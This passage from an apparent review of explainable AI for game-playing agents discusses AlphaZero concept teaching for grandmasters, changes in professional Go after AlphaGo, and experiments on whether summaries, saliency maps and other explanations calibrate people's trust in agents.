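AlphaZero may not use such a direction to choose its moves, just as a network may not use the information a probe finds in it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's 2023 preprint, describes a test of this for familiar chess themes. When the researchers pushed the network's activity in a theme's direction, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. This result supports the method, but the test used human themes with labelled puzzles, so it doesn't show that the newly discovered directions also influence AlphaZero's moves.

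### Choosing concepts worth teaching

Most of the directions found this way were useless for teaching, because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues worked from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, in order to favour ideas that it learned late. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the other.

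Next, they checked whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's examples. They trained it to match the final version's choices on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For the concepts whose results they show, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought the student to a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

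Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They learned the concept more slowly than the students who had studied examples of it, and they also improved less on other random positions. So the examples were better lessons in general, and some of what they taught wasn't specific to the concept.

The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted the main directions in which the activity varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from $k$ of the human directions, $u_i^h$, and from $k$ of AlphaZero's, $u_i^a$:

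$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta} \Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Bigr\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Bigr\rVert^2$$

The novelty score is the error left by the human directions minus the error left by AlphaZero's, so errors of 0.40 and 0.25 give a score of 0.15. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. The teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, so about 17 in every 1,000 remained.

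The novelty score is weak evidence that an idea is new to people. The concepts came from AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions would tend to fit them better even if people already knew them. Players may also know ideas they rarely use in games.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The preprint names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts that no other player was given, with four puzzles per concept. They first chose a move in each position without help. Then they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the main lines from its search. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts without help. The researchers divided the puzzles at random between the first and last stages, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They published the scores without saying which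 player each belonged to.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the natural move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. Because of this, White can benefit several moves later from giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. Provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the grandmaster missed the combination. That player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

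Another concept involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in a later one, rejecting a pawn advance because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's assessment, keeping that pawn would leave the black rook badly placed. The preprint concludes that the grandmaster probably didn't learn this concept.

### How much the scores can show

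Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their counts. By the usual formula, eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But a test that counts only how many concepts went up or down gives p = 0.11, and a few different answers would change the result. Schut and colleagues reasonably call the study a proof of concept.

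The larger problem is the lack of a control group. The article describes a comparison with random positions for the student networks but nothing similar for the grandmasters. The puzzles all came from positions where AlphaZero's choice is hard to find, and many answers were quiet or odd-looking moves. After seeing a dozen of these, a player might stop choosing the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that players at this level already search for unusual ideas. They could have tested it by teaching each player half of the concepts and then setting puzzles on all of them. Scores would rise mainly on the taught concepts if players had learned those specifically, but on all the concepts if players had become more inclined to choose odd moves in general.

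*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, argues that grandmasters often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss a critical move later in the line. If so, their low initial scores reflect weaker calculation than AlphaZero's rather than a missing concept. Some evidence in the preprint supports this, since grandmasters in the final stage often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played another. But weaker calculation alone doesn't explain why the scores rose, unless the lessons made the players calculate unusual moves more carefully.

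It is also unclear whether the players could say what they had learned. They were never given a name or description for any concept. Their written comments on each puzzle explain particular moves quite well. One player called the bishop move "clever" and described how it spoils Black's plan. But the general descriptions of the concepts came from the researchers, who admit that the link between two examples may not be obvious. A player can find good moves without such a description but would need one to teach the idea to someone else.

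Even with these limits, the study tested what players retained once they no longer had help, which most research on explanation leaves out. The rise in their scores in the final, unaided stage therefore reflects something they had learned. The explanation that produced it consisted of moves and lines of play, in positions that the researchers had chosen by looking inside the network. Nobody compared those positions with ones that a good chess coach might have picked.

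### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 the DeepMind program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Free programs of similar strength followed from 2017, and professionals began to train with them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 to measure how play changed. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game.

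The Go program KataGo served as the judge. For each position, it picked its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move, $W_{\text{AI}}$, and after the move the professional played, $W_{\text{human}}$. The quality of the professional's move, in percentage points, is

$$\text{quality} = 100 - (W_{\text{AI}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

If KataGo's move would give a 55 per cent chance of winning and the professional's gives 52, the move scores 97.

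Quality was comparatively flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also found the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in their records. That move normally comes later each year because there are more earlier games to repeat. After 2016 it suddenly came sooner, so players were leaving familiar openings earlier.

The table shows their estimates of average quality, in percentage points relative to ordinary moves before superhuman programs arrived. The estimates allow for differences between players and between stages of the opening.

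| Kind of move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

A player who gains 0.6 points per move would give away about 18 fewer points over the first 60 moves, since she makes 30 of them. An opponent who had learned as much would cancel the advantage.

New moves improved most, by about 1.1 points, but they started from a lower level and remained slightly worse than ordinary ones. Each game has only one new move, so the extra improvement of 0.5 points, spread over 60 moves, adds less than 0.01 to the average. New moves therefore account directly for very little of the overall gain. Novelty might still matter indirectly if an early new move leads to positions that players handle better. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement, although their title suggests it did.

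Their design lets them date the change quite precisely. Sixty-six fairly flat years followed by a sudden rise make a slow cause, such as better schooling, unlikely. However, the programs became available to almost everyone, so there is no comparison group of similar professionals who lacked them. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, come closer to such a comparison. They studied 749,190 professional moves from around the release of an AI Go program and found that players made fewer and smaller errors afterward, especially early in the game. Younger players improved more, as did players in countries with more exposure to AI. This pattern is consistent with players learning from the programs, though young players may learn faster from any new source.

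### Did players only memorise the programs' moves?

Several tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that professionals did more than memorise the programs' moves without understanding them. Their moves improved after 2016 even when the researchers left out the ones that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games differ from every earlier game by move 21, so players could hardly have memorised a response to the whole board. Players also responded better even when their opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred move, which would take them out of any memorised sequence.

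To test whether the new openings were copies, the researchers generated 600,000 moves by having a program play itself. They added these to the records as if they dated from just before the change, so that a human move repeating one of the program's sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests show that players did more than recite whole openings, but they are less able to rule out memorisation of smaller patterns. Go players learn sequences for a single corner and reuse them whatever is happening elsewhere on the board, so a player could combine several memorised corners into a position that nobody has seen before. A move that KataGo ranks second may be another program's first choice, but these tests would still count it as the player's own.

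### Seeing the moves or seeing the analysis

For 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, professionals could study its games but could not use it to analyze positions of their own. Leela Zero, a free program, was released in October 2017. With it and the study tools that followed, a player could set up any position, see the estimated chance of winning, try her own move and follow the program's reply. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used this sequence of events to study whether players can learn from moves alone.

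The researchers examined 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. They used Leela Zero to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Over whole games, the average loss was 3.5 percentage points per move. To track changes over time, they averaged the losses over the first 50 moves for each player in each month and controlled for lasting differences between players.

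The gap between the professionals and the program hardly changed while only AlphaGo's moves were available. It narrowed gradually but clearly after the release of Leela Zero. Almost all of the improvement came in the first 50 moves, with no visible change between moves 51 and 140. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning, not just its actions, and take this as evidence for explainable AI.

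Professionals who were doing military service when the programs became available showed no improvement, which supports the conclusion. This makes a general drift in professional play, or in how the program evaluates it, less likely as the cause. But military service probably also leaves less time for playing and studying Go, so the comparison can't separate the effect of access to the programs from the effect of practice.

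Players learned from Leela Zero, which was also used to score their moves, so those who merely copied its style would also seem to improve. The 2023 study reduces this worry because it found a similar rise when KataGo scored the moves. A cheating case also tests the measure. In 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in an online match, which she later admitted. Her first 50 moves in that match gave away 1.02 points on average, compared with 2.35 in her other games. The measure therefore reflects a program's help, but it doesn't distinguish help during the game from learning beforehand. Cheating is unlikely to explain the general trend, which began well before the pandemic moved important matches online.

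### Could strong moves and practice be enough?

People may learn from superhuman agents simply by seeing strong moves and practising, with no explanation at all. The Korean record is evidence against the simplest version of this account, because over a year of access to AlphaGo's games made little difference. However, Leela Zero gave players several new things at once:

- a strong move in any position they chose, including those from their own games
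- an estimate of how much a bad move cost
- the continuation that the program expected
- an opponent to practise against at any hour

Only the estimates and continuations are explanations in any sense. A player who tried ten alternative moves in one position would get ten strong replies from a program, but only one from a published AlphaGo game. The improvement could have come from this much larger supply of moves, or it could have been a delayed effect of AlphaGo's games, if professionals needed more than 19 months to absorb its style. The dates separate the period of published games from the period of free programs, but they can't show which feature of the programs mattered.

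Even the analysis gives no reasons in words. Suppose a player's move lowers her chance of winning from 52 to 47 per cent, and the program shows how the opponent would exploit it. She learns that the move was a mistake and what follows from it, but has to work out the principle herself. This feedback on her decisions is much like what a strong training partner provides, and it involves none of the saliency maps or probes that researchers use on agents. The grandmasters learned in a similar way, except that researchers used the network's internal activity to choose the positions they saw. The evidence therefore supports letting players query a program more than it supports explaining the network to them.

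An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving groups of players the same positions and the same study time. One group would see only the program's moves, another would also see its estimates and continuations, and a third would just practise. All three would then play new positions without help. Schut and colleagues suggest a step in this direction. Their proposed tool would let players try their own moves against AlphaZero while studying a concept, but they haven't tested it.

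Some of the change in professional Go also began too early for superhuman programs to have caused it. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call tension, the degree to which the fates of different groups of stones depend on each other, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They repeatedly added a stone at random and recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would control each area changed. A position is tense when one added stone changes the forecast for many groups together.

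Tension was roughly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues link the early rise to the first Go programs based on random simulated games, such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were much weaker than professionals, and the study has no comparison group, so the timing is only suggestive. Higher tension doesn't necessarily mean better play, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games. Professionals now seem to leave more fights unresolved at once than they used to, as strong programs do. They still make more errors as those fights accumulate in the middle of the game, where Shin, Kim and Kim also found no improvement.

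## Explanations and trust among users and the public

An explanation that makes people trust a game-playing agent more can leave them worse off. Suppose a player wins 60 per cent of her games but can let an agent play for her instead. Half of the available agents are sound and win 90 per cent of their games, and half are faulty and win 40 per cent. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when every agent comes with an explanation that makes it look thoughtful.

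| | Players who let a sound agent play | Players who let a faulty agent play | Games won overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 30% | 67.5% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 80% | 65.5% |
| Perfectly calibrated trust | 100% | 0% | 75% |

With the explanations, players rely on the agents 85 per cent of the time instead of 50, but they win slightly fewer games. Their trust is less well calibrated because they now treat sound and faulty agents almost alike. If only one agent in ten were faulty, the same explanations would raise the share of games won from 78 to 83 per cent, because the extra trust would mostly go to sound agents. Better results for users therefore do not prove that their trust is well calibrated either.

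Researchers often measure trust just by asking users about it. The eight strategy-game players who tried Zhang and colleagues' causal graphs rated their agreement with three statements about trust. The averages were 4.38 for confidence that the agents would act as explained, 4.00 for being able to anticipate their moves and 4.75 for the explanations being consistent with their strategies. Zhang and colleagues interpret these ratings as strong trust. But the players never saw an unreliable agent, so the ratings can't show whether they would have trusted one just as much.

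*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes a better design that compares people's trust with the measured performance of the system they used. Participants earn a bonus for estimating the system's quality accurately, so they gain nothing by reporting more or less trust. The system classified skin lesions, but researchers could use the same design for games by paying people to estimate how often an agent will win.

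### How a summary picks its moments

To choose clips for a strategy summary, Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a position $s$ as the gap between the agent's predicted rewards for its best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If Pac-Man is at a junction and the agent predicts 10 for one corridor and −40 for the other, where a ghost is waiting, the importance is 50. In an empty part of the maze with predictions of 10 and 9.5, the importance is 0.5. The algorithm ran each agent through 50 games and kept the five most important moments, replacing the least important one whenever it found a more important one. Each clip lasted 40 steps, including ten after the chosen moment.

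The five clips in a summary might all show the same kind of narrow escape. To avoid this, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary, and replaces that clip only if the new moment is more important. This lets a less dramatic but different situation stay in the summary.

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments in which Amir and Amir tested these summaries on 88 people recruited online. Participants compared Ms. Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training and picked the better player. They were right significantly more often with either version of the algorithm than with randomly chosen clips, and the variant helped most when the agents were hardest to tell apart.

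The best-minus-worst formula worked less well for Huber and colleagues' own agents, which had nine joystick actions. Two of the three agents rarely used some of them. An agent learns little about actions it doesn't try, so its lowest prediction may be meaningless. Huber and colleagues switched to the gap between the predictions for the best and second-best actions, and Septon and colleagues later did the same. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) instead subtracts the average prediction from the best one.

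| Predicted rewards | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −40 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 10, 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10, 9.5, −40 | 50 | 0.5 | 16.8 |

The last row shows why no version is always right. If the agent has never properly tried the action rated −40, best-minus-worst makes an ordinary moment look critical. But if the −40 is a real danger and the two good actions are "left" and "up-left", which often have the same effect in Pac-Man, best-minus-second-best discards a moment when a wrong turn would be fatal.

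All three formulas also depend on the agent's own predictions. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous will predict similar rewards for approaching and avoiding them, so its summary may leave out the situations it handles worst. Sequeira and Gervasio note that clips chosen by importance tend to show an agent at its best. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a different criticism, that some of the positions with the highest importance in a small version of Pac-Man had Pac-Man right next to food, where the right move is obvious.

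### Chosen clips and heat maps in Pac-Man

Huber and colleagues tested whether these summaries, with or without saliency maps, help people understand and appropriately trust neural-network agents. Of their three Pac-Man agents, one learned from the normal score, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

The 133 participants watched short videos of five moments from each agent's play, with the score hidden. About half saw moments drawn at random, which mostly showed common situations, and the rest saw moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Half of each group also saw a green saliency map laid over the video.

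Participants first selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing them for wrong ones. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. Huber and colleagues use these choices to measure appropriate trust.

| Summary | Average score for choosing objects | Chose the better agent |
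|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Chosen moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Chosen moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

People who saw random moments did little better than guessing when they compared agents. Among people who saw no saliency maps, those shown selected moments did significantly better than those shown random ones, both at comparing agents (p = 0.014) and at choosing objects (p = 0.008).

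The saliency maps did not significantly improve either result. Among people who saw random moments, the average score for choosing objects was half as high with the maps, so the maps may have misled them. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps helped (p = 0.965). A test for harm would give a p-value of about 0.035. The maps were more promising when people described the agents' strategies in their own words. Among those who saw chosen moments, descriptions scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

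In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its saliency map lit up many parts of the screen, because it seemed to be using more information. The agent had actually not yet learned which information mattered. Someone who reads the maps this way would trust a weaker agent more than a stronger one, even though the weaker agent's map accurately showed what affected its output.

Picking the better of two agents is also only a partial test of calibrated trust. Someone who greatly overestimates both agents can still pick the better one, and even that agent may play worse than that person does.

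Admoni and colleagues found that people preferred their language model's written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and identified agents at least as well with the summaries. According to one summary, an agent avoided moving obstacles well but behaved inconsistently when the obstacles were close together. A warning like this could help people decide when to rely on the agent, although identifying agents doesn't test whether it does.

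### When people take control

Calibrated trust can also mean relying on an agent in some situations and stepping in during others. Huang and colleagues tested whether seeing an agent's critical states, the positions where it strongly prefers a few actions to the rest, helps people decide when to step in.

The researchers began with Pong and 72 online participants. Some read only that the agent won 95 per cent of its games. The researchers showed the others small sets of supposedly critical positions that they had assembled by hand. One set was correct, while others contained a mistake, such as a paddle moving the wrong way, or omitted a type of shot that the agent needed to return.

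Participants trusted the agent much less when they saw it make a wrong move (p < 0.0001). An omission did not significantly change their ratings, perhaps because it is hard to notice what is missing. This is a serious weakness, because an agent's failure to recognise a danger would appear in a summary as an omission. Almost half of those who saw the correct set were also needlessly cautious, choosing to take control in positions similar to ones they had just watched the agent handle well.

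In a second experiment, 60 people judged two agents that steered a car through simulated motorway traffic. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once every 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds, crashed about once every 640 steps, and failed in a few simple situations that the better agent could handle. One group saw ten critical positions for each agent, another watched a minute of each agent's driving, and a third saw randomly chosen positions.

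Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in various traffic situations. Those who had seen critical positions were more willing to take control from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other groups showed no significant difference between the two agents. Those who had seen critical positions also tended to trust the better agent more, but this difference was not significant.

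The people who saw critical positions were less likely than the other groups to take control from either agent. The display therefore raised trust in both agents, though more in the better one. Whether that helped depends on when people stepped in, but the main statistical test combined seven critical situations, some that the worse agent could handle and some that it could not. Counting necessary and unnecessary interventions separately would show more directly how well trust was calibrated.

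### More trust in agents that failed every time

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) measured understanding and trust. Their agents gathered ingredients for imaginary coffee recipes in a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. After each agent had trained in a fixed layout, the researchers removed, moved or blocked an object. The agents had never encountered such changes, so they failed or took an inefficient route.

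The explanation was a picture of the situation in which the agent would have taken the right action. To train, these agents use a world model, a network that predicts the next situation $s_{t+1}$ from the current one $s_t$ and an action $a_t$. Singh and colleagues added a second network that works backwards:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \quad \text{(forward)}, \qquad P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \quad \text{(reverse)}$$

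The forward model predicts what would have followed if the agent had taken the action the user wanted. The reverse model then estimates what the world should have looked like beforehand. For example, if the agent walked past a stove that someone had moved, the resulting picture might show the stove in its old place.

Seventy people watched four failures and tried to identify what had gone wrong by choosing an object and a description of what had happened to it. Random guesses would be right one time in 16. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw the pictures from the reverse model.

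| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an unnecessary object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a necessary object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This large improvement may not mean that people understood the agent's policy much better. The reverse model was trained only on the original layout, so its pictures probably resembled that layout, and people could find the change by comparing the two images. An ordinary picture of the training layout might have worked just as well, but no group saw one.

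People who saw the pictures also reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034), which Singh and colleagues count as a success. But all the agents these participants had seen had failed or performed badly, so the increase isn't evidence of better calibration. Some of the extra trust could still be reasonable, because a person who knows that an agent fails when someone moves the stove can sensibly rely on it when the stove hasn't moved. The questionnaire also asked about "the tool", which some people may have taken to mean the error report, and the report had helped them. Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking people to predict whether the agent will succeed in each of several new layouts.

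*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot did something that damaged the trust of 38 participants. By the end, those who had heard an explanation gave an average trust rating of 7.89, nearly as high as before, compared with 6.21 for those who had not. The robot was not a trained game-playing agent, but the result matters for any system that explains its mistakes. Trust ought to recover if the explanation gives people good reason to expect better behaviour, but a convincing excuse for a fault that will happen again could restore it just as well.

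### Judging whether an update helped

Developers often retrain agents, and people tend to assume that a new version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested ways to help people notice when an update is worse. An agent moved around a small grid, earning 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each step.

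In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent and corrected any action she disagreed with. The system then proposed a replacement from a small bank of pre-trained agents, choosing the one that best matched all her corrections so far. In the control group, which accepted every update automatically, updates improved the agent's average score over 18 test boards only 65 per cent of the time.

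The other three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. One group saw the board on which they had just given feedback, another saw a random board, and the third saw the board on which the two agents' scores differed most. The researchers analysed the results of 280 people across the four groups.

When an update made the agent worse on average, people who saw the board with the largest difference correctly rejected it 72.7 per cent of the time. Those who saw the feedback board rejected it only 42.0 per cent of the time (p = 0.0002), although everyone had read that updates could make the agent worse. People who saw the feedback board were better at judging whether the agent had improved on that board, recognising 89.8 per cent of improvements there, compared with 77.7 per cent for those who saw the board with the largest difference.

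People were almost equally satisfied with these two displays, rating the feedback board 4.98 and the largest difference 4.90. They felt that the feedback board showed more clearly how their corrections had changed the agent. As with the Ms. Pac-Man goals, people's feelings about an explanation poorly predicted how well they judged the agent.

At the end, participants decided whether they or their final agent should play a game for a bonus. Among those who had seen the largest differences, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who did not (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference. This is closer to evidence of calibrated trust than a rise in ratings would be, because people in this group were more likely to rely on better agents. However, Solomon and colleagues don't report testing whether the relationship was significantly stronger in this group than in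 the others.

The method may also be hard to use outside the laboratory. The researchers found the board with the largest difference by using the exact point values that the user was supposed to care about. With those values, the system could calculate which agent was better and report the result to the user. The display would be more valuable if nobody could write down the user's preferences, but then the system would need another way to choose the board. A single board can also mislead the user if the agent that does better on it does worse on most others.

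### A teammate that announces its plans

In Overcooked, players share a kitchen and must coordinate to prepare and serve food. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, used an agent with two levels. A manager chooses one of twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and a worker carries it out. Because the chosen subtask directs the agent's movements, announcing it gives a teammate accurate information about what the agent is trying to do.

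Constant announcements overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the researchers limited the announcements to useful moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way, and left at least six seconds between them. Fourteen people read the announcements, ten heard them, and fourteen played without any. Each person played four 80-second games.

People with explanations averaged 114.2 points, compared with 125.0 for those without (p = 0.136). The reported figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of explanations from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for players like these, but the results are consistent with moderate harm, no effect or a small benefit. Scores improved fastest among people who heard the announcements, by 11.2 points per game compared with 5.4 for those without explanations, though this difference wasn't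 significant either.

People who heard the announcements also tended to rate the agent as less trustworthy (p = 0.100). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that this was because the manager sometimes changed its decision halfway through a task, so the agent announced one thing and did another. If so, lower trust would be a reasonable response to an unpredictable teammate, but a study that defined success only as increased trust would count it as a failure.

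### Public matches

Many people have encountered game-playing agents through public matches, where developers and commentators explained the play to viewers. The evidence from these matches amounts to case reports, since nobody controlled what viewers saw or tested how well they understood it.

In the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would not normally play at that stage. Some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind's researchers later said that AlphaGo's network, which had first trained on human games, put the chance that a human would choose the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because its search through possible continuations rated it highly.

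The move's low probability was a good explanation of why it looked strange, but not of why it was strong. People took the low probability as a sign of creativity because AlphaGo won, and might have cited it as a sign of a fault if AlphaGo had lost.

AlphaGo made a serious mistake in the fourth game, after a brilliant move by Lee. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the program's estimate of its chance of winning was still around 70 per cent at the time of the mistake and fell only several moves later. Viewers who relied on that estimate would have kept trusting AlphaGo for several moves after the mistake.

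The dispute over AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, was about the conditions of play. In January 2019, DeepMind showed it beating two professionals 5–0 each. The company pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than its opponents. Critics replied that the average did not reflect its short bursts of fast, extremely precise actions during battles, when speed matters most. The winning agents could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. A version that had to use the camera lost a live game to one of the same professionals. DeepMind later tested AlphaStar with a camera and tighter limits on its actions.

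Viewers wanted to know whether AlphaStar had won through strategy or through physical advantages, so they needed a record of its fastest actions and a clear account of what it could see. A saliency map would not have settled the argument. A description of how an agent was tested can therefore matter more to the public than an explanation of its network.

In 2025, viewers could also read the reasoning that language models wrote while playing games. Anthropic streamed its Claude model playing Pokémon, and the data science platform Kaggle broadcast a chess tournament between general-purpose language models. The written reasoning can reveal obvious errors, such as a plan to move a piece that has already been captured. But a model may not have chosen a move for the reason it gives, even if that reason is sensible, and fluent writing may make a weak player seem stronger.

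*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the confidence AI agents express can mislead users. It suggests testing whether people calibrate their trust better when they see reliability figures based on an agent's past behaviour. For example, when a model rates its position as winning, a chess broadcast could also show the percentage of past games it won after giving that rating.

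### From paid participants to the public

Opinion surveys can reach far more people than these experiments, but they can't show whether explanations calibrate trust, because researchers would need to know how reliable the system in question is. Questions about AI in general also cover systems such as chatbots and medical software, so the answers may not apply to an agent that plays Go.

The experiments use agents of known quality, but their participants differ from the public in ways that could affect the results. Fernandes and Sardinha recruited from the academic community, and their participants had an average age of 25 and rated their familiarity with gaming at 8.1 out of 10. People who play a lot of games may need less help to work with an agent.

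Huber and colleagues recruited online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada who had good records on earlier tasks. About 35 per cent were women. When asked whether highly capable AI would be good or bad for humanity, their average answer was 3.95 on a scale where 5 was extremely positive. People more suspicious of AI might respond differently to the explanations.

Technical knowledge may also affect how much saliency maps help. Some participants in Huber and colleagues' study had taken an AI course or done AI research. Among them, those who saw chosen moments with saliency maps picked the better agent in an average of 2.5 out of three comparisons, while those who saw the same moments without maps averaged 1.6. These groups had only four and five people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, experiments on computer science students would overstate how much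 the maps help everyone else.

Singh et al. and Solomon et al. recruited people with an average age of about 41, so their samples are less dominated by young adults. But Solomon et al.'s participants completed a tutorial, passed a quiz, played three practice games and spent about 25 minutes on the study, and the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check or gave no useful feedback. Someone who sees a short clip of an agent in the news has none of this preparation, and no bonus for judging the agent correctly.
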